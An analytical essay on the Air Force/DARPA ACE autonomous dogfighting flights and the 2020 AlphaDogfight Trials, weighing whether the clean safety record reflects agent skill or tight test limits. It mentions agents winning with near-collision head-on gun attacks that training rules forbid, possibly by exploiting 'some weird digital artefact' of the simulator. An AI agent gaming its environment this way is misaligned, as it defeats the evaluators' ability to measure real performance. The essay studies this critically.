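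A team would need about 3,000 clean flights to show from those flights alone that the rate is below one in a thousand, so 21 flights could not show it. The ACE team relied on the trips and the crews, and never proposed to prove its agents safe by counting flights. The small number of flights is a problem only for people who treat the clean record as evidence that the agents themselves were safe.

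Air Force F-16 pilots often fly practice fights, and the fleet has lost roughly one jet a year to midair collisions. Almost any competent pilot would finish 21 flights without a collision, and so would many pilots whom instructors would want to ground. Interventions are more informative because they are more common than crashes, but their number also depends on how much the safety pilot will tolerate.

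### The tactic that won in 2020

The AlphaDogfight Trials of 2020 show what an agent may do when it doesn't have to follow the training rules. In *AlphaDogfight Trials* (2022), DeMay, White and colleagues, who worked at the Johns Hopkins laboratory that ran the contest and had the data, attribute Heron Systems' victory to aggressive and highly accurate forward gun attacks. In the final, Heron's agent won all five fights against an F-16 weapons instructor, call sign Banger, mostly by scoring kills as the two jets first passed each other. Each fight began with neither side at an advantage.

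According to the Center for Public Integrity, a news organization that covered the final, the agent turned toward its opponent at once, flew straight at it while firing, and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. Against other programs, this approach produced 213 kills and 16 deaths. Banger had watched those fights and tried to evade, but he never fired a shot. He lasted longest in the fifth fight, when he used hard climbing and diving turns to survive the first passes.

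Like Heron's agent, Lockheed Martin's, which finished second, also shot from the front. It chose between several specialized programs during a fight, and one of them, according to *Mastering the Digital Art of War* (2024), took aggressive shots from the side and head-on even when they were unlikely to hit. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* reports that Lockheed Martin's agent also beat a weapons-school graduate 5–0.

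The training rules forbid this tactic by requiring attackers to break off gun attacks from ahead at 9,000 feet. Heron's engineer Benjamin Bell told Aviation Today (2020) that the agent, which issued about ten commands a second, had to be sure of keeping its opponent inside a one-degree cone for the next three seconds. If the jets were closing at 1,200 miles per hour, they would cover about a mile in that time, so the whole attack would take place well inside the 9,000-foot limit. The closest pass would also have broken the 500-foot minimum, at about a fifth of that distance.

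Air Force training rules allow head-on passes, which the X-62A flew in 2023, but forbid shooting on the way in or passing too close. The Center for Public Integrity slightly overstates the limit when it says that pilots in training may not face each other directly. If the agents followed the rules, as the DARPA speaker said they did, neither the X-62A nor the F-16 could claim a gun kill at the first pass. The first pass had usually decided the fight in 2020, but in 2023 the agent had to win afterward by out-turning its opponent.

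It is hard to tell whether the rules removed a useful tactic or one that worked only in the simulator. Colonel Dan Javorsek, who ran ACE at the time, said after the final that the agent might have been exploiting "some weird digital artefact", Verdict reported. The simulator also gave the agent exact knowledge of both jets. A real pilot who destroys an oncoming aircraft at close range may fly through the wreckage, which is one practical reason not to train that way. But Banger said the agent was not limited by the doctrine pilots learn, and an enemy who did not care about surviving might not be either.

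### Conditions the agents did not meet

The 2023 dogfights left out several conditions, including head-on gunnery. The training rules excluded some, and the team's own margins, the jet's equipment or the design of the program excluded the others. The altitude and separation figures in the table come from Shield AI, and the Air Force has not confirmed them for September 2023.

| Condition | What kept it out | Do human pilots practice it? |
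|---|---|---|
| Fighting below 10,000 feet | The team's altitude floor | Yes, as low as 300 feet with restrictions |
| Passing within 1,000 feet | The team's minimum separation | Yes, down to 500 feet |
| Gun attacks from ahead at close range | Training rules | No |
| An opponent who ignores the rules | Training rules | No |
| Finding the opponent with the jet's own sensors | Equipment and program design | Yes |
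| Several aircraft in one fight | Program design | Yes, up to eight |

A jet turns differently near the ground because the air is denser. At the same speed and angle of attack, a wing produces about 37 percent more lift at 5,000 feet than at 15,000 feet. A defender can also dive toward the ground and force the attacker to choose between following and pulling out. Human pilots practice a limited version of this, in which the fight normally ends once the defender has turned through 180 degrees. An agent that can't fly below 10,000 feet doesn't get even that limited practice.

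The separation limit ruled out the closest gunshots, which are the easiest to aim. An F-16's wings look about 1.9 degrees wide from 1,000 feet and 3.8 degrees from 500. Keeping the agent outside 1,000 feet therefore made aiming harder than in a real fight, because the target looked smaller. It also made the flying easier, because an agent that breaks off early does not have to manage the final few hundred feet, where a small misjudgment sends the attacker past the target or into it.

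The F-16 pilot in September 2023 was trying to win but followed the same rules. When the two aircraft approached head-on, each side could expect the other to steer right and not to ram. An enemy who knew the agent would always give way could fly straight at it and make it turn first. *Search* lists uncooperative opponents among the things the X-62A tests did not include.

The opponent also cooperated by supplying its own position, presumably over a data link, so the agent did not have to find it. Search describes this for the ACE set-up in general and does not single out the September flights, but nothing published contradicts him. The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Begins Upgrade Program to Expand Autonomy Testing* (2025) reports that the upgrade to give the X-62A a new radar began only in late 2025. Agents first used a live infrared sensor in the 2026 intercepts.

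This gave the agent a considerable advantage. A human pilot has to keep the opponent in sight while pulling several g, looking over one shoulder and flying the jet. Pilots who lose sight of a defender must turn away from where they last saw it and report the loss by radio. An agent with a good data link always knows where the opponent is. DeMay and his colleagues called it unrealistic that agents had perfect information in the 2020 trials. After the live dogfights, The War Zone described keeping track of an enemy up close as the next big challenge.

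Exact positions also made the flights safer, so the clean record partly reflects the quality of the data. Search notes that a jet without satellite navigation may misjudge its position by 0.8 nautical miles or more for each hour of flight. At that rate, about 80 feet a minute, the error could reach 800 feet after ten minutes, which is most of a 1,000-foot separation limit, and the opponent's position could be off by just as much. Infrared cameras lose a target that does not stand out against the sky, and radar can mistake one distance for another. An agent that had never encountered such errors might break a rule in flight even though its position data showed it following them all.

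### The case that the limits were fair

Hefron told reporters that the test was meant to show that the team could safely test agents in air combat. Given that purpose, the limits were part of the experiment. The agents still had to obey the rules while fighting in a real jet against a human pilot whose moves nobody had programmed.

The comparison with 2020 supports the view that making an agent give up its most successful tactic, without making it useless, is harder than letting it do whatever wins. In AlphaDogfight that year, one of the four finalists flew into the ground three times on the last day, and the winner passed within 100 feet of its opponents. Three years later Shield AI, which had bought the winning company, was one of the teams whose agents flew a real F-16 under the training rules.

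The Air Force trains its human pilots in the same way. They never practice head-on gunnery at close range or fight opponents who are willing to ram them, yet their training fights are still accepted as tests of skill and not only of obedience to the rules. In the least restricted fights, the rules set no limits on maneuvering above 5,000 feet beyond the aircraft's own, which leaves plenty of room to be good or bad at dogfighting. The 2023 tests may even have measured skill better because the agents lost the shot at the first pass and had to maneuver for position, as pilots do.

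This argument is weakest where the agents' limits were stricter than a human pilot's. Pilots practice at closer range and lower altitude, using their own eyes and sensors. The Air Force also has reasons to expect them to adapt once the rules no longer apply, since they know that the altitude floor is there to keep them from hitting the ground and that combat will have no floor. An agent learned the floor as a number below which it lost points, and may fly badly in situations its training never included.

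### The case that the tests showed compliance

A skeptic could argue that the agents had little freedom to fail. The Air Current describes the conditions in which the AI controlled the jet as "tightly constrained", and Gray called every test point low risk. This caution is a credit to the test team, but it also meant that even a bad agent could do little harm, so a clean record under those conditions is weak evidence of an agent's quality.

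An agent can also comply with the limits by not fighting. One that flew level at 20,000 feet and passed every opponent 2,000 feet to the right would never break a rule, trigger a trip or give a safety pilot reason to take over, but it would lose every fight. A safety record is therefore impressive only alongside a score, and officials withheld the score.

The ACE agents were not that passive. Valpiani said the jets flew aggressively, with nose-to-nose passes and vertical maneuvering, and he and Hefron said the agents performed well. But both men were describing their own program, and neither gave numbers. "Performed well" could describe most levels of ability between timid and skilled.

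Skeptics have a weaker case if they accuse the program of hiding how the limits shaped the tests, because Hefron and Valpiani told reporters that ACE was not primarily about dogfighting. Others made stronger claims. Kendall called the work "transformational" and later said the fight was roughly even, and a company selling AI agents claimed a win rate of 99.9 percent. The limits undercut these claims about skill more than they undercut Hefron's claim about safe testing.

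### What would settle it

The two readings mostly agree on what happened but differ on two factual questions. One is whether the agents were pushing against the limits or flying well inside them. The other is whether the agents would still fight well if the limits changed.

Four kinds of data from the existing flights would go a long way on the first:

- the result, starting position and agent version for each fight
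- every disengagement, with its cause: a trip, the switch or a radio call
- the closest approach to the other jet and to each limit
- the same starting positions flown by a human pilot in place of the agent

The human comparison matters most, because nobody knows how often a good pilot would trip the X-62A's limits in a hard fight. If the agents and a human pilot both tripped them in a third of their fights, the trips would be better evidence about the limits than about the agents. If the human almost never did, the agents were relying on the system to stop them. Data on closest approaches would be just as useful. A cluster just above the minimum allowed distance would suggest that the agent was using all the room it had, while passes of several thousand feet every time would suggest caution.

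Measuring skill requires more flying. It takes about 200 fights with the same version of an agent to tell whether it wins 60 percent of them or only half. At the 10 to 12 fights per flight that Kendall described, that is 17 to 20 flights, nearly as many as in the entire 2022–2023 campaign. A few dozen fights would be enough to identify an agent that nearly always won or nearly always lost.

To test the second matter, the team would have to change the limits, which it could do without endangering the crew. A software opponent can break every training rule, fly head-on at the X-62A and refuse to turn, because a collision with it does no harm. Engineers could also delay or drop the data about the opponent in mid-fight to see whether the agent turns away, as a pilot must, or flies on toward the other jet's old position. The December 2022 flights used software opponents, but officials have not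 said whether any were allowed to break the rules.
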